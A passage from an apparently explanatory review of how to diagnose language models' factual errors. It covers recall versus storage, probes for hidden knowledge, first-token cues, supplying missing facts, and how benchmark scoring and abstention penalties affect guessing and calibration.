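| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

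GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. The paper's introduction gives the range as 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 58% of these facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65%.

Reasoning recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take the contrast with encoded facts as evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. The comparison rests on little data for the strongest models, since Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40 of the facts tested. Reasoning might also do better on encoded facts because a model that has stored a fact has probably also stored related ones, which it could use to work out the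 answer.

They have better evidence against another explanation, that reasoning only makes the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. Variety could raise the number of correct answers from none in eight to two in eight, but it could not make a model answer correctly nearly every time. In most of the models trained to reason, reasoning also increased the number of questions answered correctly almost every time. It reduced that number in three of the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only told to think step by step.

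In the Gemma 3 family, larger models recalled a larger share of the facts they had stored. The 1-billion-parameter model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4-billion version 24% and the 27-billion version 47%. These figures partly contradict the researchers' conclusion that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them. Recall failures became more common with size mainly because the larger models had stored many more facts that they could fail to recall.

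### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models make more errors about obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues conclude that this is mostly a problem of recall, though the usual explanation is that models never learned the facts. They compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

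This holds for the number of errors, because failures to recall were far more common than failures to encode in both groups. It is less clear that rarity affects recall more than storage. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing from the model (5.5% against 0.5%). Among encoded facts, the model was only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare one (36.7% against 15.4%). Because nearly all the popular facts were encoded, the gap in encoding could hardly have been large in percentage points.

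Models also have trouble with reversed questions. Berglund and colleagues (2024) named the reversal curse after finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?" In the Wikipedia test, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it reversed that order. But in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were easier than those in the article's order for nine of the models and about as hard for the other four.

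Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions and fail only to produce it in one. Their results show that the models store the fact, but not that they store it in both directions, because a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question with the forward association alone. Asked which of four lighthouses Marta Quell designed, it can recall the designer of each and pick the one that matches. A model that reasons before answering can do the same without being given options, by listing candidate lighthouses and checking them one by one. That would explain why reasoning cut GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

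Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions worded like the article with questions in everyday language, and found no significant effect of wording. The tests compare overall scores, so a model's answers about individual facts may still depend on wording.

### How far the rules create the gap

The encoding rule is much easier to satisfy than the knowledge rule. If a model had an 80% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of two questions 96% of the time but all four only 41% of the time. That is a gap of 55 points, even though no question is harder than any other. Real questions about one fact aren't independent, so the gap should usually be smaller.

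GPT-5 fails to recall 35% of the facts it has encoded under the actual rule, which requires passing both the two direct questions and the two reversed ones. If passing the direct questions were enough, it would fail to recall 17%, so about half of its recall gap comes from requiring the answer in both directions. That is a reasonable requirement for a model that knows a fact, but it is stricter than the standard most users would apply to a single answer. Changing the 0.5 threshold matters less. Even at 0.99, the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, and reasoning still brought out more than 10% of the facts that models otherwise failed to recall.

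The original context may also help a model infer an answer it has not stored. One passage introduces a Scottish band, gives its city, year of formation and three of its members, and stops before the bassist's name. A model that only associates a certain bassist with Glasgow bands of the 1980s could complete it correctly. The researchers reduced this problem by removing facts that seemed guessable. To measure how much inference remains, a tester could run the encoding questions on facts newer than the model's training text, where every correct answer must be an inference.

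Facts from Wikipedia are also easy to learn, because other sites copy and paraphrase its articles, so most of these facts probably appear many times in the training data. The high encoding rates therefore don't conflict with the singleton-rate theorem, which concerns facts that appear only once in training. They are also weak evidence of how often models store facts about private lives or from company documents.

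### Answers that a model never gives

A probe can look for a stored fact without relying on any prompt to bring it out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ask whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

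The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it produces the answer or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a linear probe that reads the model's internal state after the question and a proposed answer. The researchers say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe yields a higher K than every score based on the output.

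One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave the candidate answers these scores:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
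| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight correct-incorrect pairs, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. Some margins are narrow, such as 0.080 for "Volvo" against 0.065 for "BMW Group".

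Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best K from the output (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). The probability of "True" always gave the highest K of the output scores, so these models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

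For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. The figure is 7.2% if the model must also have given the true answer a probability below 1%. If these cases are real, even 1,000 failed attempts don't show that a model doesn't know the answer, so Simhi and colleagues' six attempts are far too few.

Some of these cases may be luck. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, and the probe put the true answer first in about one in six of those. Luck is more likely when there are fewer different wrong answers. A random ranking would put the true answer first one time in five against four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, but almost never against several hundred. A tester could check for luck by adding a false but plausible answer that the model had never produced and counting how often the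 probe ranks it first.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that models would express much of this hidden knowledge in the right context. If so, a better prompt could reveal it without a probe.

### Supplying the beginning of the answer

People with a name on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Their main results exclude single-token answers, because the first token gives those away.

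Supplying the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors in every model. The share was 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest models, and the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters were also in that range. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the gains didn't come from simply having a first token supplied. The size of the effect also depends on the tokenizer. The first token usually covers several letters in English but is often a single letter in Russian, where the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested. The smaller gain in Russian therefore doesn't mean that the models had stored fewer of the answers.

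A correct start also makes guessing easier. A model that doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may still guess Paris when told that the answer begins with P. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions whose answers were of the same type and had first tokens to which the model assigned about equal probability. They then tested each question with both starts. For example, questions about the 1900 and 1908 Olympics might each get "P" for Paris and "L" for London. Each start was right for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels out any general tendency to continue one of them more confidently. They used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's own leading candidates.

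Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This is clear evidence of some stored knowledge, but not of much. If a model chooses at random whenever it doesn't recognize the right start, it recognized the start in only 20% to 33% of cases. Most of the corrections on such questions could still be informed guesses.

Sok and colleagues also gave the models 16 attempts with reasoning and no cue. At least one attempt succeeded for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected in Llama 3.1 8B, and for 62% in the 70B version. This criterion differs from the one Calderon and colleagues use for encoded facts, although Sok and colleagues describe them as the same. The Wikipedia test excludes reasoning when it measures encoding and requires more than half of the gradable answers to be correct. One success in 16 is much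 easier to achieve, since a model with a 5% chance of guessing right each time would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

### Supplying the fact

The most direct test is to put the missing fact into the prompt. Even if the error disappears, the model may have already known the fact but failed to apply it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) report errors of this kind in *KLEAR*. They collected wrong answers by Korean models to Korean exam questions and had GPT-5.4 classify each error from the model's written reasoning. In some cases the model had recalled a fact incorrectly. In others it had stated the right rule but misjudged when the rule applies. One question that calls for such judgment asks how to protect a very large bank deposit. Deposit insurance covers a limited amount at each institution, so the model has to realize that the money should be spread over several banks.

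The researchers then supplied the relevant knowledge for 702 questions and asked two of the models again. The table shows how many of the errors disappeared.

| Type of error | K-EXAONE | Solar Open |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a fact incorrectly | 91.0% | 84.7% |
| Stated the right rule but misjudged its scope or condition | 75.9% | 78.9% |

Recall errors disappeared more often, but the difference was only 15 points for one model and 6 for the other. A tester who treated every corrected error as a knowledge gap would misdiagnose most of the errors in the second row. The supplied text may have spelled out the condition that the model had misjudged, or a second attempt may sometimes have been enough. Asking again without adding anything would show how often a second attempt is enough. GPT-5.4 may also have misclassified some errors. As with letter counts, supplying the fact fixes recall failures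 as well as knowledge gaps.

An error is more informative if it remains after the tester supplies the fact. Kim and colleagues wrote 287 new questions that require the same knowledge as existing exam questions but make it harder to apply. In the easier group, the model must judge whether a case meets the condition of a single rule, while in the harder group two or more rules compete. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, answered the new questions with and without three relevant facts, which the researchers prepared without looking at those questions.

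When the prompt supplied the facts, every model except Aya Expanse 32B scored between 83.3% and 100% on the easier group. Scores on the harder group were between 62.7% and 94.3%. Adding statements about how the rules relate to one another raised all eight models' scores on the harder group, by 2.9 to 15.3 points. Many of the remaining errors therefore seem to come from failures to apply the knowledge. Some could still come from missing knowledge, because an exam question typically required about eight rules and facts, and the prompt supplied only three.

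### One failure, different states of knowledge

Two errors with the same label can differ in what the model has stored. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this knowledge-state aliasing and measures it in Qwen3-4B. When the model failed to recall a fact in a fill-in-the-blank question, it still chose the right answer from several options 37.8% of the time. Some of these correct answers may be guesses, although the researchers moved the right option through four positions to make guessing less effective.

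Failures to apply knowledge were just as mixed. In 29.1% of these cases, the model could neither recognize nor recall the facts the researchers linked to the question, which looks like a knowledge gap. In 13.3%, it could recall all of them, which rules out a gap in those facts, though the question may have required others. A test that recorded only the failures would have grouped these cases together.

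Wrong memories also differ from missing ones. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about past events from a prediction market and then had them forecast future ones. Forecasts were worse where a model had misremembered the outcomes of similar past events, and this link was about three times as strong as the link for events the model reported not remembering. The study is observational, so the subjects on which models misremember the past may be harder to forecast. A model can abstain when it reports having no memory of an event, but it has no obvious reason to do so when its memory is false.

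A model's stored knowledge can also change while its answers stay wrong. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the material it had failed to apply, then looked at the items it still got wrong. For 57.1% of them, the pattern of what the model could recognize and recall had changed. The share for which it could recall every linked fact had risen from 12.2% to 40.9%, although its score on the application questions for these items had not changed.

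## Tests that change the reward for guessing

A model that has never seen someone's birthday can still avoid a wrong answer by saying "I don't know". The reward for guessing affects whether it does. Researchers can therefore test incentives separately from the other causes by changing the penalty for a wrong answer while keeping the questions the same.

### Why guessing pays

Under the usual right-or-wrong scoring, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses birthdays at random averages only 1/365 of a point per question, but it still outscores a model that abstains.

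Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a test-taker may hold. They assume that every question has at least one answer that earns the point. Even a test-taker who doesn't know which answer that is must give at least one answer a probability above zero of being correct, and choosing that answer earns more on average than abstaining.

They also checked the scoring of ten widely used benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (hard science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions from many fields). The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the survey doesn't measure how much developers tune their models for these tests. But the same rule also applies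 in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers normally gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing is never penalized.

### Setting a price on mistakes

To make abstaining worthwhile, a grader can subtract k points for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". Answering then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a confidence target t, the grader sets k/(1 + k) = t and solves for k:

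k = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence target t | Penalty k | Average score, answer 60% likely to be right | Average score, answer 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the formula correctly but prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 is correct for t = 2/3. With the misprinted value, a model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though it is instructed to abstain.

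Some school exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt them and to state the target in the prompt. If the target is hidden, a model that guesses readily does best under a low penalty, and one that abstains readily does best under a high penalty. Stating the target lets a single model adapt and do well under both.

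The later *Nature* version of their paper expresses the rule as a reward for abstaining. Moon explains in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) that this "open rubric" gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. At t = 0.75, a model with 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.70 if it answers and gets 0.75 if it abstains, so abstaining is the best decision, as it is under the penalty.

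The *Nature* paper tried this on four leading models. They abstained more often as t rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a program that always abstains. A model's lead over that program is

c × (a − t)

where c is the share of questions it answers and a the share of those answers that are right. A negative lead at 0.75 therefore means that fewer than three quarters of the answers were right. The models responded to the rule, but far too little.

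### Confidence before and after later training

A model can follow such a rule only if it has a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right, and training after pretraining can make that estimate worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The study sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. If a model gives 100 answers a 90% chance and 70 are right, the gap in that band is 20 points. The average gap was 6 points in the base models and 19 in the tuned ones, and it grew to 22 when the tuned models received the question in their usual chat format.

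The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when a user supplied it. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, they rated their own answers 18 points higher on average. Calibration improved when an answer was presented as the user's, so at least part of the overconfidence comes from the format of the conversation.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* attributes the loss of calibration to benchmarks that measure only accuracy. Comparing base and tuned models can't confirm this, because tuning changes much more than the reward. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows one open model, Tulu 3, through its stages of training. Confident errors had grown almost tenfold by the end of preference tuning, which teaches a model to produce answers raters prefer, and 13.7-fold by the end of the final stage, reinforcement learning.

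Moon's results suggest that much of this growth is a change in the scale of the models' confidence. In four families of open models, preference tuning raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 points on average and left accuracy nearly unchanged. Adjusting each model's confidence with a single number removed nearly all of the added miscalibration, and the models still ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before. Their scores under the open rubric improved during preference tuning.

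For models that reason, the result also depends on when the tester measures the model's confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, a model's confidence before it starts reasoning only weakly predicts whether it will solve the problem. After another training method, the model could be more confident in wrong lines of reasoning than in right ones.

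### Penalties that change nothing

Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA and a set of medical exam questions. The models could abstain and were instructed to maximize their expected score. They typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. With a 100-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. A model that got 89% of the questions right, got 10% wrong and abstained on 1% would lose an average of about nine points per question.

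The researchers attribute this to training that rewards any answer over none. That is plausible, but three different faults could produce the same flat line:

- The model may have a trained habit of answering, which the prompt doesn't override.
- It may know too little about its own accuracy. A model that rates every answer at 99.9% would follow the rule perfectly and still answer everything.
- It may have a fair estimate of its accuracy but fail to compare it with the target.

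Each calls for a different experiment:

| Suspected fault | What the tester does | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of answering | Keeps the stakes fixed and changes how the prompt offers abstention, or retrains the model with a penalty | Abstention rises sharply |
| Poor knowledge of its own accuracy | Compares the model's confidence with its results, and applies the target to that confidence outside the model | Confidence hardly separates right from wrong answers, and the outside rule scores badly too |
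| Failure to apply the rule | Tells the model its chance of being right and varies the target | The decision still ignores the target |

### Applying the rule for the model

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to decide whether to answer each question and to state their confidence, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. When the penalty is 10 or more, answering raises the expected score only if confidence is above 91%. On HLE at those penalties, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51%, but its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

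The researchers then decided whether each model should answer or abstain by comparing its stated confidence with the target. On a scale where always abstaining scores 0, this raised GPT-5-nano from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten models improved, so their own decisions had made poor use of the confidence they reported. But all ten still scored below zero because too many wrong answers came with high confidence. The improvement doesn't show that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, since almost any rule that abstains more would raise the score on questions this hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a stated percentage may not be the estimate that drives a model's decision.

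Some models abstain readily, but often on questions they can answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered short factual questions and later could abstain on the same questions. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 17% and 14%. A tendency to answer rather than abstain can't explain GPT-4o's result. Its abstentions carried some information about its errors, but they also eliminated most of its right answers.

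### One line in the prompt

Moon ran the most complete set of these tests, on 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and several larger ones. Moon used questions with short factual answers and included the open rubric in the prompt. In half of the runs, Moon also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions on which models abstained.

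| Model | No added line, t = 0.5 | No added line, t = 0.9 | Added line, t = 0.5 | Added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Average of the 12 small versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

The added line had a huge effect, and raising the target had almost none. If these models have a habit of answering, a single sentence can reverse it. The line both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply, but the naming probably matters more. At t = 0.75, asking only for a short reply lowered average abstention from 20% to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no target, raised it to 55%.

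A model that follows the rule, and whose estimates don't depend on the target, never declines a question at a low target and answers it at a higher one. Without the added line, decisions broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions on average, and on 40% for one version. With the line, they rarely did. A model that abstained on 92% of questions at every target could still be following the rule if it gave nearly all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct, but those estimates would be bad.

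To check for that, Moon asked the models whether their answers were correct and converted the probability of "True" into a chance of being right, using graded answers to the same set of questions. Giving only the answers above the target produced these averages for the 12 versions:

| Target | Answered, added line | Right when answered | Answered, outside rule | Right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
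| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a target of 0.5, the models could have answered over six times as many questions and scored better, so they knew more about their own accuracy than they used in deciding when to answer. That knowledge was still limited, since the outside rule beat always abstaining by 0.092, while answering exactly the questions they had right would have beaten it by 0.237. The conversion also didn't transfer reliably between datasets. At a target of 0.75, the outside rule scored worse than always abstaining when it was fitted on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

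### Telling the model its chance of being right

The most direct test of whether a model can apply the rule takes the estimate out of its hands. Moon showed the models their own answer to a question, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule, and asked them to choose between answering and abstaining. With a stated probability of 70%, a model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. With 20% or 95%, the target should make no difference. Moon combined these cases into one measure:

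E = mean of [G(c, 0.5) − G(c, 0.9)] for c = 60, 70, 80, 85, minus the same mean for c = 20, 40, 95

Here c is the stated probability in percent, and G(c, t) is the model's probability of choosing to answer. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the target scores 0. The 12 small versions averaged 0.037.

Missing self-knowledge can't easily explain such a low score, because the prompt supplied the probability. The score fits a failure to apply the rule, with some reservations. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so Moon's prompt hadn't fully replaced their estimate. When the prompt described only a quiz with an unnamed question and answer, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. These models can make the comparison to some extent, but less well when the prompt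 includes a real answer.

Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31 with their own answers shown, though on only 20 questions each. Yet on ordinary questions with the added line, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only about three points. Applying a stated number is evidently not the main obstacle for these two models. They may lack a good estimate of their own accuracy, or have one but not use it unless someone states it.

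### When every option is wrong

A model may also keep guessing because it doesn't notice that none of the options is right. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice mathematics questions with up to ten options. A right answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1, and the prompt told the models to abstain if no option was valid. To exclude questions a model couldn't solve, the researchers counted only those it had answered correctly in every run with the full list of options.

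GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of these questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5%. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made little difference, but leaving out the warning that all the options might be invalid raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 9.1% to 31.2%.

Insensitivity to the penalty is weaker evidence here than in the other studies because no option is right. A model that detects this should abstain whatever the penalty, and one that doesn't may be too confident in its choice for a point or two to matter. The penalty was also mild: a correct answer gained 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, so answering beats abstaining at any confidence above 20%. A record of correct answers also doesn't guarantee that the model had the relevant knowledge, since it may have picked the closest option on both the full and shortened lists. The study does show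 that a model can solve a question reliably and still guess badly when the list changes.

### Training with a penalty

If models guess because of the training reward, a different reward should change how often they guess. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a deduction for a wrong one. They began with Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a deduction, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With a deduction of 1 point, fewer than 2% were wrong, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a deduction of 20 points, it abstained on every puzzle.

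On competition mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B showed what the caution costs:

| Deduction in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A small deduction nearly halved the errors and hardly reduced the right answers. Raising the deduction from 1 to 10 lowered errors by another 3.5 points, but it also lowered right answers by about 25 points. This is good evidence that the reward causes part of the guessing, since the models in each comparison differed mainly in the deduction.

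Training one model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt was much less successful. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the stated penalty during training, the model's abstention rate differed by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on targets of 0.5 and 0.9, and the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the easier target of 0.3. After training on four targets, it answered more questions at easier targets, as it should. But asking for a short reply still raised the share of questions it answered at a target of 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

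Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that a penalty for wrong answers may teach nothing to a model that never abstains during training. In their version of reinforcement learning, the model gives several responses to a question, and each response's learning signal is its reward minus the average reward of the others. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. If every response is an answer, t lowers all the rewards equally and cancels out of the learning signal.

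Their own attempts to train Qwen3-14B this way gave inconsistent results across three runs. They had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy to judge its answers. On TriviaQA, averaged over targets of 0.65 and 0.85, this selector let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own judgment let through answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Training had therefore given the selector information about the model's accuracy that the untrained judgment lacked. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches that it wasn't trained on, the selector beat the filter but still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Some of the errors were grading mistakes, in which correct answers were rejected because their wording differed from the reference, but correcting a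 sample of them didn't bring the score above zero.

### What a changed reward cannot do

Suppose a model answers 100 letter-counting questions and gets 60 right. With a target of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so it scores 60 − 40 × 3 = −60. If it learned to abstain on exactly the 40 it gets wrong, it would score 60. That would be a large improvement for anyone who relies on its answers, but the model would still count letters correctly in only 60 words. Rewarding abstention doesn't teach it which letters are in "berry" or give it more steps to count them.

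An abstention, like a wrong answer, doesn't show what caused it, and a model may abstain even when it could reach the right answer. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle solver trained with a 1-point deduction and asked it again, up to 64 times, whenever it abstained. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and errors rose by a few percentage points.

Penalties work least well on errors the model is sure of. If it puts a 95% chance on "strawberry" having two r's, then by its own estimate it should answer "two" at every confidence target below 0.95, and it will give the wrong count even if it follows the rule perfectly.

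## From diagnosis to remedy

The tests in the earlier sections can help an evaluator decide what to fix when a model gets answers wrong. The order matters because some tests take little effort and some can make later ones pointless. If the answer key is wrong, for instance, every comparison that relies on it is wrong too.

### An order for the tests

Each test in the table changes something besides the suspected cause, and the last column gives a control for that.

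| Test | What else it changes | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm which system answered, and check the answer key | Dropping faulty questions makes the test easier or harder | Drop the same questions for every model and setting |
| Rerun the question unchanged | The provider may have updated the model, and tools may respond differently | Record the versions, and run the question several times |
| Change the form of the input, for instance by spelling a word out | The input is longer and less familiar, and separators mark where items end | Put the same separators around the chunks that the tokenizer already makes |
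| Allow reasoning or a tool | Reasoning adds passes and can also bring out stored facts, while a tool may do the whole task | Replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length, and report scores with and without the tool |
| Shorten the input | Competing text disappears, and the evidence moves | Replace the competing text with neutral prose of the same length |
| Supply the fact | The prompt may give the answer away or hint at what matters | Supply a true but irrelevant fact of the same length |
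| Change the reward for guessing | The new instructions mention abstaining and may change the form of the reply | Use the same wording with a penalty of zero |

The unchanged rerun comes early because later results are compared with it. The reward comes last because it mainly affects whether a model answers or abstains, and the evaluator first needs to know whether the model is able to answer correctly.

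A faulty answer key can make a model look weak. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested twelve models on math problems in eleven languages. One problem says in English that each of a man's dogs has 13 puppies "with spots", so 801 of 900 puppies, or 89%, are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so the correct answer becomes 11%. In Bengali, the models answered 11% and were marked wrong. All twelve models scored zero on this problem and a near-copy of it in both languages. An automatic check compared the numbers in the translations but did not catch the error, because no number was missing.

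Checking the system matters most for agents, which are models that work through multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. The software that passes commands from the model to a tool can alter them on the way. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 agent failures, 56 of which were caused by that software, according to the reference labels. A language model that judged the failures from their transcripts attributed 97 of them to the agent's model. A transcript records what the model sent but not what the tool received, so an evaluator has to check the software separately.

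Rerunning an agent from a saved state may fail to reproduce its original error, even when nothing has been changed and the reruns all agree with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 situations from a test environment where tools fail at random, then restored five copies of each. They replaced the model with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the environment. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the environment's position in its stream of random numbers, and the differences disappeared once the researchers included it.

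### A hundred wrong letter counts

Suppose a model answers 250 letter-counting questions in a single pass and gets 100 wrong. The evaluator asks all 250 again in three ways. These numbers are invented:

| | Plain rerun | Word spelled out | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, now right (of 100) | 12 | 20 | 85 |
| Net gain over the plain rerun | | 8 | 73 |
| Right at first, now wrong (of 150) | 12 | 30 | 3 |
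| Right in total (of 250) | 150 | 140 | 232 |

The plain rerun fixes 12 errors although nothing has changed, because the program picks tokens with some randomness. Spelling the word out fixes 20, a net gain of 8 over the rerun, and reasoning fixes 85, a net gain of 73. With 100 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 5, so a gain of 8 could easily be luck, and the evaluator should run each version several times before drawing firm conclusions from it.

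The two gains add up to 81, but the other 19 errors don't necessarily have a third cause. Each gain counts the errors that one change fixed by itself. A model that reasons will often spell the word out first, so either change may fix the same error, which is then counted twice. An error that needs both changes at once isn't counted in either gain. With another model, the gains could add up to 30 or 130.

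The test should also include the 150 questions that the model first got right. The evaluator picked the other 100 because the model got them wrong, so their score starts at zero and can only go up, and any harm will show up among the 150. Here, spelling the word out turns 30 correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 12 in the plain rerun, and the model ends up with ten fewer right answers than before. An evaluator who retested only the errors would have missed this loss and recommended spelling the word out.

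The model succeeded when it reasoned, even without being given the letters, so it can evidently work out the spelling of most of these words from its tokens. That counts against a knowledge gap. Showing the letters without reasoning helped little, which points to the single pass as the main obstacle. But it also made 30 correct answers wrong, so the unfamiliar format may have cancelled out a real benefit from seeing the letters. To check, the evaluator could write "str-aw-berry", which has separators but still hides most of the letters. If that breaks about as many correct answers and fixes hardly any errors, the format does harm and the tokenizer may be a cause of the errors after all.

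### Causes assigned by reading

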